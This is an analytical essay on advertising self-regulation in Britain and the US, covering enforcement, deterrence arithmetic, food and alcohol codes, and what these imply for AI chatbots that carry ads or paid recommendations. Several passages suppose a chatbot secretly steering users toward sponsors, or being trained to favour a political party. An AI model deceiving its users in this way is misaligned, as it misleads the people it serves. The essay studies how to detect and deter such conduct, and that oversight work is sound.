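### What a 96% enforcement rate leaves out

The ASA enforced 96% of its formal investigations in 2025, just below its target of 97%, according to its *Performance against our 2025 objectives*. This rate covers a small part of its work, because the ASA formally investigated only 383 cases that year but resolved complaints about more than 25,000 ads. The rate also excludes misleading ads that nobody reported and no software flagged.

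Enforcement here means only that the ad changed or disappeared. A formal case can take five months, the ad can usually run in the meantime, and the company keeps whatever it earned. The remaining 4% would be at most about 15 cases, but these probably include the most stubborn advertisers, whom sanctions most need to deter.

### How often NAD cases end in referral

The NAD has fewer sanctions. Apart from referring an advertiser to a government agency and announcing the referral, it can report the ad to the platform that carried it. Its 2025 cases ended as follows, according to BBB National Programs:

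| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Advertiser changed or dropped the claims | 58 |
| NAD accepted some claims, advertiser changed or dropped others | 28 |
| NAD accepted all the claims | 6 |
| Closed for administrative reasons | 19 |
| Compliance with an earlier decision reviewed, no referral | 20 |
| Compliance with an earlier decision reviewed, then referred | 4 |
| Other referrals | 8 |
| Total | 143 |

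The original table uses abbreviations, so these descriptions are partly inferred. "RTG" evidently means "referred to government", because the list of cases uses it for a T-Mobile case that the NAD publicly referred.

On that reading, 12 of the 143 cases (8%) ended in referral. The share was higher, four in 24, when the NAD was checking whether an advertiser had followed an earlier decision. Not all of the 58 cases in the first row show an advertiser accepting a judgement against it. Davis+Gilbert's *Inside NAD 2025* (2025) explains that in several cases about weight-loss drugs and vitamin drips, the advertiser dropped its claims before the NAD had decided whether they were misleading.

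The referred companies included both small online sellers of replacement air filters and T-Mobile, one of America's largest phone companies. T-Mobile's referral grew out of a dispute between the NAD and AT&T. AT&T had run a commercial that added up the NAD's past findings against T-Mobile, although the NAD's rules prohibit using its decisions in advertising. When the NAD demanded that AT&T withdraw the commercial, AT&T sued, alleging that the NAD had "intimidated multiple TV networks" into dropping it, according to MediaPost's *T-Mobile Refuses To Participate In NAD Proceeding*.

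T-Mobile then refused to take part in a new case that AT&T had brought over its 5G network, citing confidentiality concerns raised by the lawsuit. On 10 December 2025 the NAD announced it would refer T-Mobile to the FTC and state attorneys general. Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* (2025) reports that AT&T dropped its lawsuit nine days later, after the NAD agreed to retract its letter. The settlement left open how far an American standards body can go in asking media companies to refuse an ad. British media owners, by contrast, accept the ASA's rulings as binding.

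### What the FTC does with referrals

A referral to the FTC usually leads to a phone call or a letter, and very rarely to a lawsuit. Mary Engle, then the FTC's associate director for advertising practices, gave figures for the 50 cases that the NAD referred between January 2011 and August 2016. Kelley Drye's *FTC Associate Director for Advertising Practices Elucidates the Commission’s Handling of Referrals* reports that 22% of the companies went back to the NAD at the FTC's suggestion, and FTC staff resolved another 20% of the cases without a formal investigation. In another 22%, staff took no action or the outcome was unclear. One case (2%) led to law enforcement.

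In an article for BBB National Programs, Alexander Goldman, a lawyer at the NAD, counted 38 referrals that the FTC closed between 2015 and 2018. Fourteen of the advertisers changed or dropped their ads, 13 returned to the NAD, and three satisfied the FTC with non-public information. The FTC took no action on the other eight. Goldman concludes that ignoring the NAD is a bad gamble. His employer benefits if advertisers believe this, and he left out cases that were still open, but his figures do show that most companies that refused to deal with the NAD gave way once the FTC contacted them.

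The process can take months, or years when a company resists. In 2018, Conair dropped its claim that Cuisinart was "The Most Trusted Name in the Kitchen" about two months after the NAD referred the claim. The NAD referred Coorga Nutraceuticals in December 2013 over a supplement that supposedly got rid of grey hair. The FTC sued in 2015, and in September 2016 it announced that the defendants had agreed to pay $391,335.

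In *AMG* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the FTC's usual method of obtaining financial redress for deceptive practices, and Congress has not restored it. The FTC has also sometimes declined referrals for lack of time. In 2020, the operator of GoFreeCredit.com refused to take part in a case about whether its "free" credit score required a subscription. The FTC decided not to act, citing resource allocation and enforcement priorities among its reasons, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's April Closing Letters*.

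The FTC's resources have probably not improved since. In May 2025 the FTC (2025) told Congress that it expected its staff to fall to the lowest level in ten years. Four months later, its head of consumer protection, Christopher Mufarrige, told the NAD's conference that it would keep taking referrals. But an advertiser who knows these figures might reasonably expect to ignore the NAD, wait for the FTC's letter, and then comply at little cost.

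### How the power to fine changes the bargain in Britain

In April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gained the power to decide for itself whether a company has broken consumer law, and to fine it if so. Before that, it had to take the company to court or negotiate a promise to stop. The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The CMA can also order refunds. Mayer Brown's *We're Just Getting Started* (2026) adds that liability can reach parent companies, so a large group may not be able to protect itself by working through a small subsidiary.

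The CMA used its new power cautiously at first. In the year to April 2026 it opened investigations into 14 businesses and sent 157 advisory and warning letters, according to Gordons' *CMA reflects on its launch of direct consumer enforcement* (2026). By October it had opened 20 investigations. Cochrane's *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) reports that in the six months since April the CMA had settled seven cases, imposed more than £11.8 million in fines and ordered more than £2.3 million in refunds or compensation.

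The first fine was for £473,000, which the CMA imposed on Euro Car Parks for not responding to a formal request for information. The CMA had not yet opened an investigation into whether the company had broken consumer law. Euro Car Parks appealed, and CMS's *Car park operator gets a ticket* notes that the company did not have to pay until a court had decided the appeal. By contrast, an advertiser who ignores the ASA's letters risks only another breach of the code.

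The new power makes the ASA's offer more attractive. Previously, a company whose ad broke consumer law risked prosecution or a civil case only if an enforcer was willing to take it to court. The CMA can now fine such a company without going to court first. British law still requires enforcers to consider whether it is desirable to leave such matters to "established means" such as the ASA, so a company that cooperates early has a fair chance of avoiding the CMA.

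The change has been limited so far. The ASA's formal backstop is still Trading Standards, which needs a court order, and the CMA's cases have mostly concerned hidden fees, pressure selling and fake reviews rather than scientific claims like the one in the shampoo ad.

### When a penalty is large enough to deter

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain by doing so. Let *G* be the gain from the breach, *p* the chance of getting caught, and *F* everything the company loses if it is caught. Breaking the rule stops being worthwhile, on average, when

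*p* × *F* > *G*, so *F* > *G* / *p*

If a misleading ad earns a small online seller £2,000 and the chance of getting caught is 5%, the penalty has to exceed £2,000 / 0.05 = £40,000 to deter the seller. A critical ruling could easily cost a national bank that much in lost customers, but it would rarely cost an unknown seller as much, since most of the seller's customers will never hear of the ruling and the seller can start again under another name.

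The formula also shows how a standards body can deter breaches without fines. For a breach earning £2,000, if monitoring raises the chance of detection from 5% to 20%, the necessary penalty falls from £40,000 to £10,000. Removing the ad sooner reduces the gain. The ASA's scanning software and its arrangements with platforms therefore partly replace a fine, though they would have to be very effective to replace it entirely for such a breach.

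The CMA's settlements can be put through the same calculation. If the refunds roughly equal what a company gained, then *F* is the fine plus the refunds, and the fine deters only if the chance of getting caught exceeds refunds / (fine + refunds):

| Company | Fine | Refunds | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold's Gym, Wayfair and Buy It Direct, combined | £6 million | £0.44 million | 7% |
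| AA and BSM driving schools | £4.2 million | £0.76 million | 15% |
| Marks Electrical | £0.7 million | £0.6 million | 46% |

Mondaq's *Hidden fees, heavy fines* reports that the driving schools had left compulsory booking fees out of their initial online prices. The Marks Electrical case was about how the retailer presented optional extras at its online checkout. Marks Electrical's *Conclusion of CMA Investigation* states that the company's fine would have been £1.2 million without a settlement discount. With that fine, the necessary chance of detection would have been 33%.

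These percentages are rough, because refunds may be larger or smaller than the real gain, and a public investigation costs a company more than the fine. Still, 20 investigations in 18 months is very few for a whole economy, so most companies' chance of getting caught was probably even lower than 7%. That chance may be rising, because the CMA found some of its early cases by using AI agents to check online shopping sites for breaches, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA issues first fines under its new UK direct consumer enforcement powers* (2026).

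A high maximum fine may not deter an AI provider if violations are rarely detected. If the maximum is 10% of turnover and the chance of detection is 5%, the threat of a fine can deter only gains below 0.5% of turnover. A provider with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £1 billion, but secretly selling recommendations would still be profitable on average if it brought in more than £50 million. Loss of trust might deter the provider anyway, since its users can switch to another chatbot. Better detection would help more than a higher maximum, because paid steering is so hard to find.

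### Who could refuse service to an AI system

Most companies that use AI to sell things depend on other companies, much as advertisers depend on media owners. A shop's AI sales assistant might run on OpenAI's model and a rented cloud server, and reach customers through Apple's app store. If the assistant kept citing made-up clinical trials, any of these companies could cut it off.

British media owners usually refuse an ad because CAP asks them to. They belong to trade bodies that are members of CAP, and their terms for accepting ads refer to its code. AI suppliers have their own usage rules, but no equivalent of the ASA gives them rulings to act on. Each supplier would have to judge its own customers, and would lose their payments if it cut them off.

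A refusal would also do more damage, because a cloud company that closes an account may shut down an entire business, while a magazine that rejects an ad leaves the advertiser free to write a better one. Any such system would need safeguards like CAP's, which include a deadline, a chance to reply and a way to reverse mistakes. Judging by AT&T's lawsuit, a US system might also need protection against legal challenges from the companies it cut off.

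This arrangement fails when the provider is the offender. If OpenAI or Google sold hidden recommendations, it would control both the model and the service people used. Apple could remove ChatGPT from its app store, but people could still open it in a browser. Google has its own app store and its own cloud. A cloud company could threaten to stop hosting a large AI provider, but if it followed through, it would lose one of its biggest customers.

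Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, create a different gap. Once someone has a copy, they can run it on their own computers, and the developer can't take it back. But the user still needs a way to reach people. A social network can remove an account that uses such a model to post fake reviews, and a search engine can refuse the user's ads. Gatekeepers can do much less about a chatbot on a private website, because its owner can move it to another host.

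CAP's two-year checks on poster companies might transfer better to AI. If a provider had secretly steered its users, a regulator could require, for a fixed period, that outsiders test each new model and its sponsorship instructions before release. The provider couldn't avoid this by finding another supplier. But unlike the poster industry's scheme, this requirement would need a law behind it, because only the provider controls the space where a chatbot's answers appear.

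### Which laws could reach an AI provider

Where no supplier can refuse service, enforcement depends on public authorities. Their powers differ most in whether they can punish a first offence:

| Authority or law | Possible penalty for a first breach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CMA (UK) | Up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, plus refunds | The conduct must break consumer law |
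| FTC (US) | Usually an order to stop, with civil penalties for breaking the order or certain rules | No general power to fine a first deceptive practice |
| State attorneys general (US) | Often a civil penalty for each violation | Laws and budgets vary by state |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |

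The CMA has already applied consumer law to AI. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says a business is responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. In one example, which is close to paid steering, a service that uses an agent to recommend deals should disclose how it ranks them and any links it has with the suppliers.

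In July 2026 the CMA began investigating how Microsoft had told subscribers about changes to Microsoft 365, including the addition of its Copilot assistant. In November, when Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK, the CMA (2026) reported that Meta had made its terms fairer to consumers after several weeks of discussions. Neither case concerned persuasion by the AI itself, but Meta changed its terms without a ruling or a fine, which is how the ASA settles most of its cases. The CMA's power to fine must have helped.

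The FTC can act against a deceptive chatbot under the same general ban it applies to ads. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies that offer AI companions to report on their advertising, safety and data handling. Such orders collect information and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Mufarrige told the NAD's conference that month that AI fraud was a priority, but the agency would prefer the "scalpel of enforcement" to extensive new rules.

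State attorneys general can add to this, and the NAD has begun referring cases to them. When a Massachusetts pregnancy centre did not respond to a complaint that its website misled people about its services, the NAD referred it to the state's attorney general and reported it to social media platforms, according to Olshan's *NAD Expands Its Referral Processes to Include Attorneys General*. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so 10,000 deceptive conversations could in theory cost a provider $25 million, though a court would have to decide whether each conversation was a separate violation.

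The EU AI Act has the highest fixed maximum fine. Fines for breaking its ban on manipulative systems became available on 2 August 2025, six months after the ban took effect. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the ban. Most other breaches, such as not telling people that they are talking to an AI, carry a lower maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Under the Act's original timetable, that disclosure duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, as did the European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to the same lower maximum.

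Unpaid persuasion is the hardest case for these laws, since it may involve neither a sale nor any harm that the AI Act recognises. A provider's own promises could give regulators another basis for action, though it would be harder to act against a provider that made none. The CMA expects companies to present AI agents as they actually work, and the FTC can treat a false statement about a product as deceptive. If a provider advertised its chatbot as politically neutral and then secretly trained it to favour one party, a regulator could ask whether the company had misled its customers, and might not need to decide whether the chatbot's arguments were manipulative.

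## Who writes the codes, who pays for them and who can ignore them

A weak code isn't useful even if sanctions make companies follow it. An industry that writes its own rules may define the problem so narrowly that its members can comply without changing much, and one that pays for enforcement may pay too little. British advertising has some protection against both risks, while food and alcohol marketing show what can happen where there is less.

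### Where the ASA's money comes from

The ASA gets most of its money from a 0.1% levy on the cost of advertising space, so a company that spends £1 million on posters contributes £1,000. A second levy of 0.2% applies to some bulk-mail contracts. According to the ASA's *2025 Financial Report*, the money is collected by two separate boards that do not tell the ASA which companies have paid, Asbof for non-broadcast advertising and Basbof for broadcast. The ASA Council therefore can't tell whether it is ruling against a large contributor.

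Most of the Council's members come from outside the industry, which gives further protection. The industry has more control over writing the rules. CAP consists largely of trade bodies for advertisers, agencies and media owners, while a separate Advertising Advisory Committee comments on proposed changes from the consumer's perspective. The ASA's *2025 Advertising Advisory Committee report* acknowledges an "asymmetry" between CAP's full-time staff and a committee that meets only occasionally, but adds that good briefing papers narrow the gap.

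The levy suits an older advertising market. Stephen Woodford, who runs the Advertising Association, writes in *The ASA is vital to the success of the advertising industry* that the funding model has hardly changed since 1974 and relies heavily on spending that passes through agencies. Many small businesses now buy ads directly from Google or Meta. Online ads make up about 75% of British advertising spending. The ASA made a small loss in 2025 for the third year running, on an income of £12.6 million.

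Guy Parker, the ASA's chief executive, warned in the annual report that the industry, including the platforms, could not take its stake in its own regulation for granted. Asbof wants the big platforms to collect a levy from advertisers who buy from them directly, and has set up a taskforce to find a permanent solution. Woodford writes that Google and Meta have pledged "substantial" interim support.

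That support solves one problem but creates a conflict of interest. Digital platforms already supplied about £1 million of the ASA's income in 2025, or 8%, and the ASA knows who these contributors are. It also depends on them for data, because Google and Meta control the ad libraries that it searches. The conflict is limited while the ASA rules mainly on advertisers, but it would grow if the ASA began to judge the platforms' own conduct.

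### A court's objection to combining the roles

On 8 December 2026 the High Court ruled that CAP had acted without lawful authority when it decided for itself that ads broke the code and had them removed from Facebook. *Advertising body CAP acted without lawful authority, High Court rules* (Young, 2026) describes the case, relying largely on a statement from the company that brought it.

The company, Tax Returned, helps people reclaim overpaid tax. In February 2024 it found that Meta had rejected its best-performing ad, which had run for about six years. It later discovered that CAP, presenting itself as the ASA, had reported the ad to Meta without warning the company or asking for its side. CAP eventually conceded that the ad had never broken the code, but did not concede that it lacked the power to act.

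Mrs Justice Ellenbogen held that CAP's powers to judge ads and enforce the code had no basis in domestic law. She added that long practice could not create a power that had no legal foundation. The powers therefore failed the European Convention on Human Rights' requirement that any restriction on free expression be prescribed by law. She also warned that, on CAP's view of its powers, making, interpreting, applying and enforcing the rules would be "concentrated within a single industry body".

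The ruling concerned CAP's decisions, not the ASA Council's, but it casts doubt on CAP's fast procedure for asking platforms to remove ads, at least where the ASA has not already ruled against the advertiser. CAP could probably reduce the risk by leaving the judgement to the ASA and giving advertisers a proper chance to reply, but removals would then take longer.

### Food pledges and their definitions

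Codes on advertising food to children have one of the weakest records in self-regulation. In the US, large food companies launched the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative in 2006. Its members promised to advertise only "better-for-you" products in media aimed at children, but at first each company defined the term itself. According to *Protecting Children From Harmful Food Marketing*, the approved products included high-sugar cereals, some toaster pastries, and drinks with 10% fruit juice and 16 grams of sugar per six-ounce serving.

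The companies also defined which advertising was aimed at children. They left out packaging, shop displays and ads during prime-time shows that children watched with adults. A television programme typically counted as a children's programme only if children made up at least 35% of its audience.

A percentage threshold can exclude the programmes with the most child viewers. Suppose a cartoon has 100,000 viewers, 60,000 of them children, and a talent show has 5 million viewers, 1 million of them children. Children make up 60% of the cartoon's audience and 20% of the talent show's, so the pledge covers only the cartoon. A company could move its ads for sweets from the cartoon to the talent show and reach nearly 17 times as many children without breaking its pledge.

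The American initiative later tightened its rules. It introduced common nutrition criteria in 2014, revised them in 2020, and lowered the audience threshold to 30%. Powell, Leider and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Children’s Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television*, used ratings data from about 41,000 households to measure what children saw before and after these changes. The figures for children aged 6 to 11 were:

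| | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurant ads seen per child per year | 4,860 | 1,046 |
| Of these, seen in programmes with at least 35% children | 1,745 | 52 |
| Unhealthy share of food and drink products in ads, all programmes | 82.3% | 68.4% |
| Unhealthy share in members' ads, programmes with at least 35% children | 94.6% | 51.0% |

"Unhealthy" here means high in saturated fat, trans fat, sugar or sodium, under guidelines that American government agencies had drawn up.

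Children saw 78% fewer food ads in 2022 than in 2013, but the pledge probably explains little of the drop, because children were also watching much less television. Between 2013 and 2016, the number of food ads they saw fell by 13% while their viewing time fell by 20%, so they saw slightly more food ads per hour of viewing.

The pledge seems to have had more effect on what its members advertised in children's programmes, where the share of their food ads that were for unhealthy products fell by almost half. But by 2022 only 5% of the food ads these children saw were in such programmes. Lowering the threshold again would not have helped much, since even a 20% threshold would have covered only 18% of the ads. Powell and colleagues suggest restricting ads by time of day instead, which would protect children whatever they were watching.

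Companies could also choose not to join. Members accounted for 73% of the food ads that children aged 2 to 5 saw in children's programmes in 2013, but only 29% in 2022. Most of the remaining ads came from companies that had made no promises.

### Before and after Canada's nutrition criteria

In a similar Canadian initiative, companies chose their own audience thresholds of 25% to 35%. Kellogg's counted Froot Loops as a "better-for-you" cereal. By December 2015, the members had replaced their separate nutrition criteria with a common set.

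*The effectiveness of the food and beverage industry's self-established uniform nutrition criteria* (Potvin Kent, Smith and colleagues, 2018) compared food ads on Toronto television in May 2013 and May 2016. The study took a random tenth of the programmes whose audience was at least 35% children, identified the food ads in the first half hour of each, and rated the products using a British government nutritional scoring system.

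The share of members' ads that featured less healthy products fell from 93.3% to 78.5%, about the same as the 80.0% for companies that had made no pledge. Under a stricter system from the Pan American Health Organization, nearly all the members' ads in both years featured products with too much fat, sodium or sugar.

The percentages also don't show that the number of ads increased. Members ran 120 food ads in the 2013 sample and 187 in the 2016 sample, although the second sample contained fewer programmes. The number of ads featuring less healthy products rose from about 112 to 146. A rule about the proportion of healthy products doesn't limit how much advertising children see.

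The initiative set no nutrition criteria for chocolate or sweets because members were not supposed to advertise them to children under 12. But 31 of the members' 187 ads in 2016 were for chocolate or sweets. Companies may not have counted these ads as advertising to children under their own definitions. The sample covers one city in two separate months, so the numbers could easily vary, but the weakness in the definitions does not depend on the sample.

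### Why industry and independent findings differ

Food companies have reported much better results. In 2020 the International Food and Beverage Alliance, an industry group, published a monitoring report on its members' pledge in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The group reported 100% compliance on television, in print and online, according to *Marketing of Food and Beverages to Children in the Eastern Mediterranean Region*.

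This result may be correct, because the industry and independent researchers measure different things. Compliance reports measure how many of the ads covered by a pledge follow it, while exposure studies count the ads that children see, whether or not a pledge covers them. The Gulf pledge applied only to children's programmes and left out shop promotions and sponsorship of children's activities. In Powell and colleagues' American data, perfect compliance in programmes whose audience was at least 35% children would have affected only 52 of the 1,046 ads that an older child saw in a year.

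Funding can also affect how a body judges disputed cases. *Effectiveness of advertising complaint mechanisms in South Africa* found that the industry-funded complaints system interpreted "child-directed" narrowly and accepted an advertiser's statement that an ad had not aired without asking for proof. The same article cites a global comparison in which children in countries with self-regulatory codes saw more unhealthy food ads than children in countries with no rules. Industries may be more likely to write codes where they advertise heavily and expect legislation, so the comparison is not good evidence that codes increase advertising.

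The findings of the broadest review of food marketing rules are more cautious than its recommendation implies. *Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing* (Boyland, McGale and colleagues, 2022), prepared for the World Health Organization, covers 44 studies of voluntary and mandatory policies. It concludes that policies can limit food marketing to children and that governments should prioritise mandatory ones.

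But all 44 studies were observational, and their measures differed so much that the reviewers could only count how many results pointed in each direction. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for children's exposure and low for purchases. Earlier assessments of mandatory rules also produced mixed results on exposure, partly because companies sometimes moved their ads to places the rules did not cover. The evidence that voluntary pledges achieved little is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular law would do much better.

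### Alcohol codes

Alcohol companies also use audience thresholds but have not always kept to them. *Youth Exposure to Alcohol Advertising on Television* examined ads during national programmes popular with young people in 25 American markets in 2010. Almost a quarter of the ads had a local audience more than 30% underage, which exceeded the limit in the industry's own codes. Removing those ads without replacing them would have cut young people's exposure to alcohol ads on these programmes by a third.

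The industry later lowered the limit to 28.4%, which was roughly the share of Americans under the legal drinking age of 21. An ad can therefore comply even if its audience is as young as the country as a whole. *Harmful Marketing* adds that no independent body oversees or enforces the American codes.

Australia's alcohol code has a complaints panel and a service that checks ads in advance, but alcohol companies and advertisers hold most of the seats on its management committee. *Analysis of Alcohol Industry Submissions against Marketing Regulation* describes a committee of six, with three representatives of alcohol companies, one of advertisers, one of the government and an independent chair. An advertiser that breaks the code faces no legal or financial penalty.

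*Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing* cites a small sample in which 82% of alcohol brands' ads on Facebook broke at least one guideline in the industry's code, but the ASA's alcohol trial found 96% of British ads for alcoholic drinks very likely compliant. The two results come from different codes, samples and judges, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to better enforcement. A sceptic would also want outsiders to judge the British ads.

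### How Britain took the definitions away from the industry

Britain has had mandatory limits on television ads for unhealthy food since 2007, but the main online restriction came from CAP's own code, which since 2017 has barred such ads from media in which under-16s make up more than 25% of the audience. Parliament approved much wider restrictions in the Health and Care Act 2022, and they took effect on 5 January 2026. Companies can no longer pay to advertise an identifiable "less healthy" product online, or advertise one on television between 5.30 am and 9 pm.

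The online ban applies however few children see the ad, so the makeup of the audience no longer matters. The law also sets the criteria for which foods are covered, so food companies no longer choose them. A product counts as less healthy only if it scores badly on the government's nutrient model and belongs to a listed category. The results can be surprising, as the title of the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *ASA rules that donor kebabs are not less healthy foods* suggests.

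The ASA applies the law day to day under a co-regulation agreement with Ofcom, which contributes to the cost. In July 2026 the ASA announced its first six rulings under the law, including bans on ads by Mars and the fried chicken chain Morley's (West, 2026, *ASA bans ads by Mars and Morley’s under new HFSS rules*). In November it ruled against Lindt and Tony's Chocolonely over paid placements on the Sainsbury's website. These ads appeared to customers who were searching for chocolate (Business Quarter, 2026, *ASA rulings expose retail advertising risks*).

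Most people who search a supermarket's website for chocolate are probably adults who already want some, so the Lindt case shows that a rule that applies regardless of audience restricts some ads that do children little harm. But with such a rule, the ASA does not have to argue with each company about how many children saw an ad.

The law itself exempts businesses with fewer than 250 employees and brand advertising that doesn't show an identifiable less healthy product, so a burger chain can still advertise its logo. ASA and CAP report that lawyers advised in early 2025 that the legislation did not clearly exempt brand advertising, although successive governments had intended it to. CAP proposed a more cautious interpretation, and ministers then postponed the law's start and amended it to make the exemption explicit.

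### A code without sanctions

Food companies could at least be found to have broken their pledges. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows how little a code may achieve when members face no penalty for ignoring it. The American chemical manufacturers' association adopted the programme in 1989, five years after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members had to commit to principles on pollution and safety, but in its early years the programme had no independent checks or explicit sanctions.

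In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program. Firms that polluted more were more likely to join. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested they improved more slowly.

A likely explanation is that membership let a heavy polluter benefit from cleaner firms' reputation without paying to cut its own pollution. Other differences between members and non-members might explain the result, and a firm that joins because it has a bad record may find it harder to improve. But the result is still a strong reason not to treat a company's signature on a code as evidence of good behaviour.

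British advertising avoids part of this problem because its code applies to advertisers whether or not they agreed to it. If the ASA rules against a company, media owners can refuse its ads. A voluntary pledge doesn't constrain companies that stay out, and it often does little to constrain those that sign.

### The case for self-regulation

Standards bodies defend self-regulation mainly for its speed, expertise and low cost. A panel of advertising lawyers and regulators, including Guy Parker, argued that self-regulation can respond to new technology faster than legislation, according to a June 2026 summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The panel also argued that rules work better when the people writing them include some who understand how companies make ads.

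The food restrictions took effect nearly four years after the Act, which supports the argument about speed. CAP can change its non-broadcast code without waiting for Parliament. Industry expertise can make rules practical to follow, but people who know the business also know which definitions will cost their companies least.

Woodford points out that the CMA is supposed to return at least £10 in benefits for every £1 of public money, and infers that the ASA does better because it covers more for less money. The ASA spent only £12.7 million in 2025, nearly all of it from the industry, to regulate ads in every British medium. But the value of its work depends on how much misleading advertising it prevents, which is hard to measure.

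Tudor Mando of the European Advertising Standards Alliance, which represents standards bodies, also said on the panel that self-regulation struggles when the law leaves no room for independent oversight or when industry won't support it morally and financially. The food and alcohol codes suggest that it also struggles when compliance would cost the industry a lot of sales. Most advertisers benefit if the public trusts advertising, so they have a reason to want other advertisers punished for lying, but a cereal company has no similar reason to want children to see fewer cereal ads.

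### AI companies as authors of their own rules

An AI provider that sells ads has even more freedom than a food company. It writes and interprets its own ad policy, judges whether it has complied, and can change the policy whenever it likes. The High Court objected to a similar concentration of roles in CAP. A court would probably allow a private company more freedom over its own product than the High Court allowed CAP, which had other companies' ads removed, but the risk of self-serving decisions is about the same.

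OpenAI has used this freedom, changing its rules on ChatGPT ads four times between March and August 2026. By August it allowed some health and finance ads, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. This does not necessarily contradict its promise to keep ads away from conversations about health, because an ad need not match the subject of the conversation it appears in. For example, a bank could advertise beside a question about holidays.

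But the promise depends on definitions, much as the food pledges did. If someone asks ChatGPT which pillow is best for neck pain and OpenAI classifies the conversation as shopping, it can show an ad and still report that it never advertises near health topics. Answer independence also depends on what counts as "influence". Under a narrow definition, a provider could honestly report full compliance while users saw what they thought it had ruled out.

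ChatGPT ads are new, and a company that starts with strict rules may have good reasons to relax some of them once it has evidence, so frequent changes are not in themselves a bad sign. But outsiders have no formal part in OpenAI's process, whereas CAP consulted publicly on its food guidance and did so again when legal advice changed its view. An AI provider could publish every version of its policy, give reasons and notice for each change, and let an independent panel decide disputed cases. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on manipulation would benefit from the same measures, because each company also interprets those rules for itself.

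### The ASA's principles for platforms

The ASA has begun asking companies that carry ads to accept some responsibility for the code. Its Intermediary and Platform Principles involve social media companies and demand-side platforms, which advertisers use to buy online ad space automatically. The ASA and CAP expected to formalise the principles in 2026 and to make online regulation more transparent and accountable.

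The final obligations were not yet public in June 2026. In its *ASA & CAP 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the law firm RPC expects that platforms will have to show evidence that their controls work on a large scale, rather than rely on removing ads after someone complains. It advises platforms to record the steps they take to prevent breaches and the results.

A chatbot provider that sells ads would be well suited to such a scheme. It could tell advertisers about the code, act on the ASA's rulings, and give the ASA data on the ads it shows. The principles would be much less useful for paid steering, because they cover ads a platform carries for others. They also depend on cooperation from companies whose money and data the ASA needs, so the ASA may hesitate to criticise a company that does the minimum.

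### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have started letting some outsiders examine them more closely than any standards body examines an advertiser. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic said it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

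A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The right to publish matters because an evaluator has no other sanction. In November 2026, METR published an assessment, based partly on internal data, of how fast Anthropic's AI research was accelerating, and said that an earlier Anthropic report had understated the acceleration. A company with a veto over criticism might have blocked that finding. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

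Unlike outside auditors of chatbot advertising, an evaluator with this kind of access could read the instructions a provider gives its model, examine payments from advertisers, and run the same conversations with and without a sponsorship. It could also test for unpaid persuasion. But the agreement would have to cover this work, and the company has to consent to the agreement. A provider that was secretly selling recommendations would be unlikely to let an evaluator look for them.

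Funding is a further difficulty, because only a few companies could pay for an AI standards body. One model is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Meta's platforms. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already given, but the board still depends on new contributions. In May 2026 Meta committed an undisclosed additional amount to keep the board running through 2028, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026).

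A levy on AI providers could raise enough to fund a regulator. At the ASA's rate of 0.1%, one provider with a turnover of £10 billion would contribute £10 million a year, most of what the ASA spends regulating all British advertising. But the ASA's levy protects its independence partly because many advertisers pay it anonymously. If three or four AI companies supplied nearly all the money, everyone would know who was paying, and losing one could cripple the regulator. A law or a long contract would have to set the payments years ahead, so that no company could reduce its contribution after an unwelcome report.
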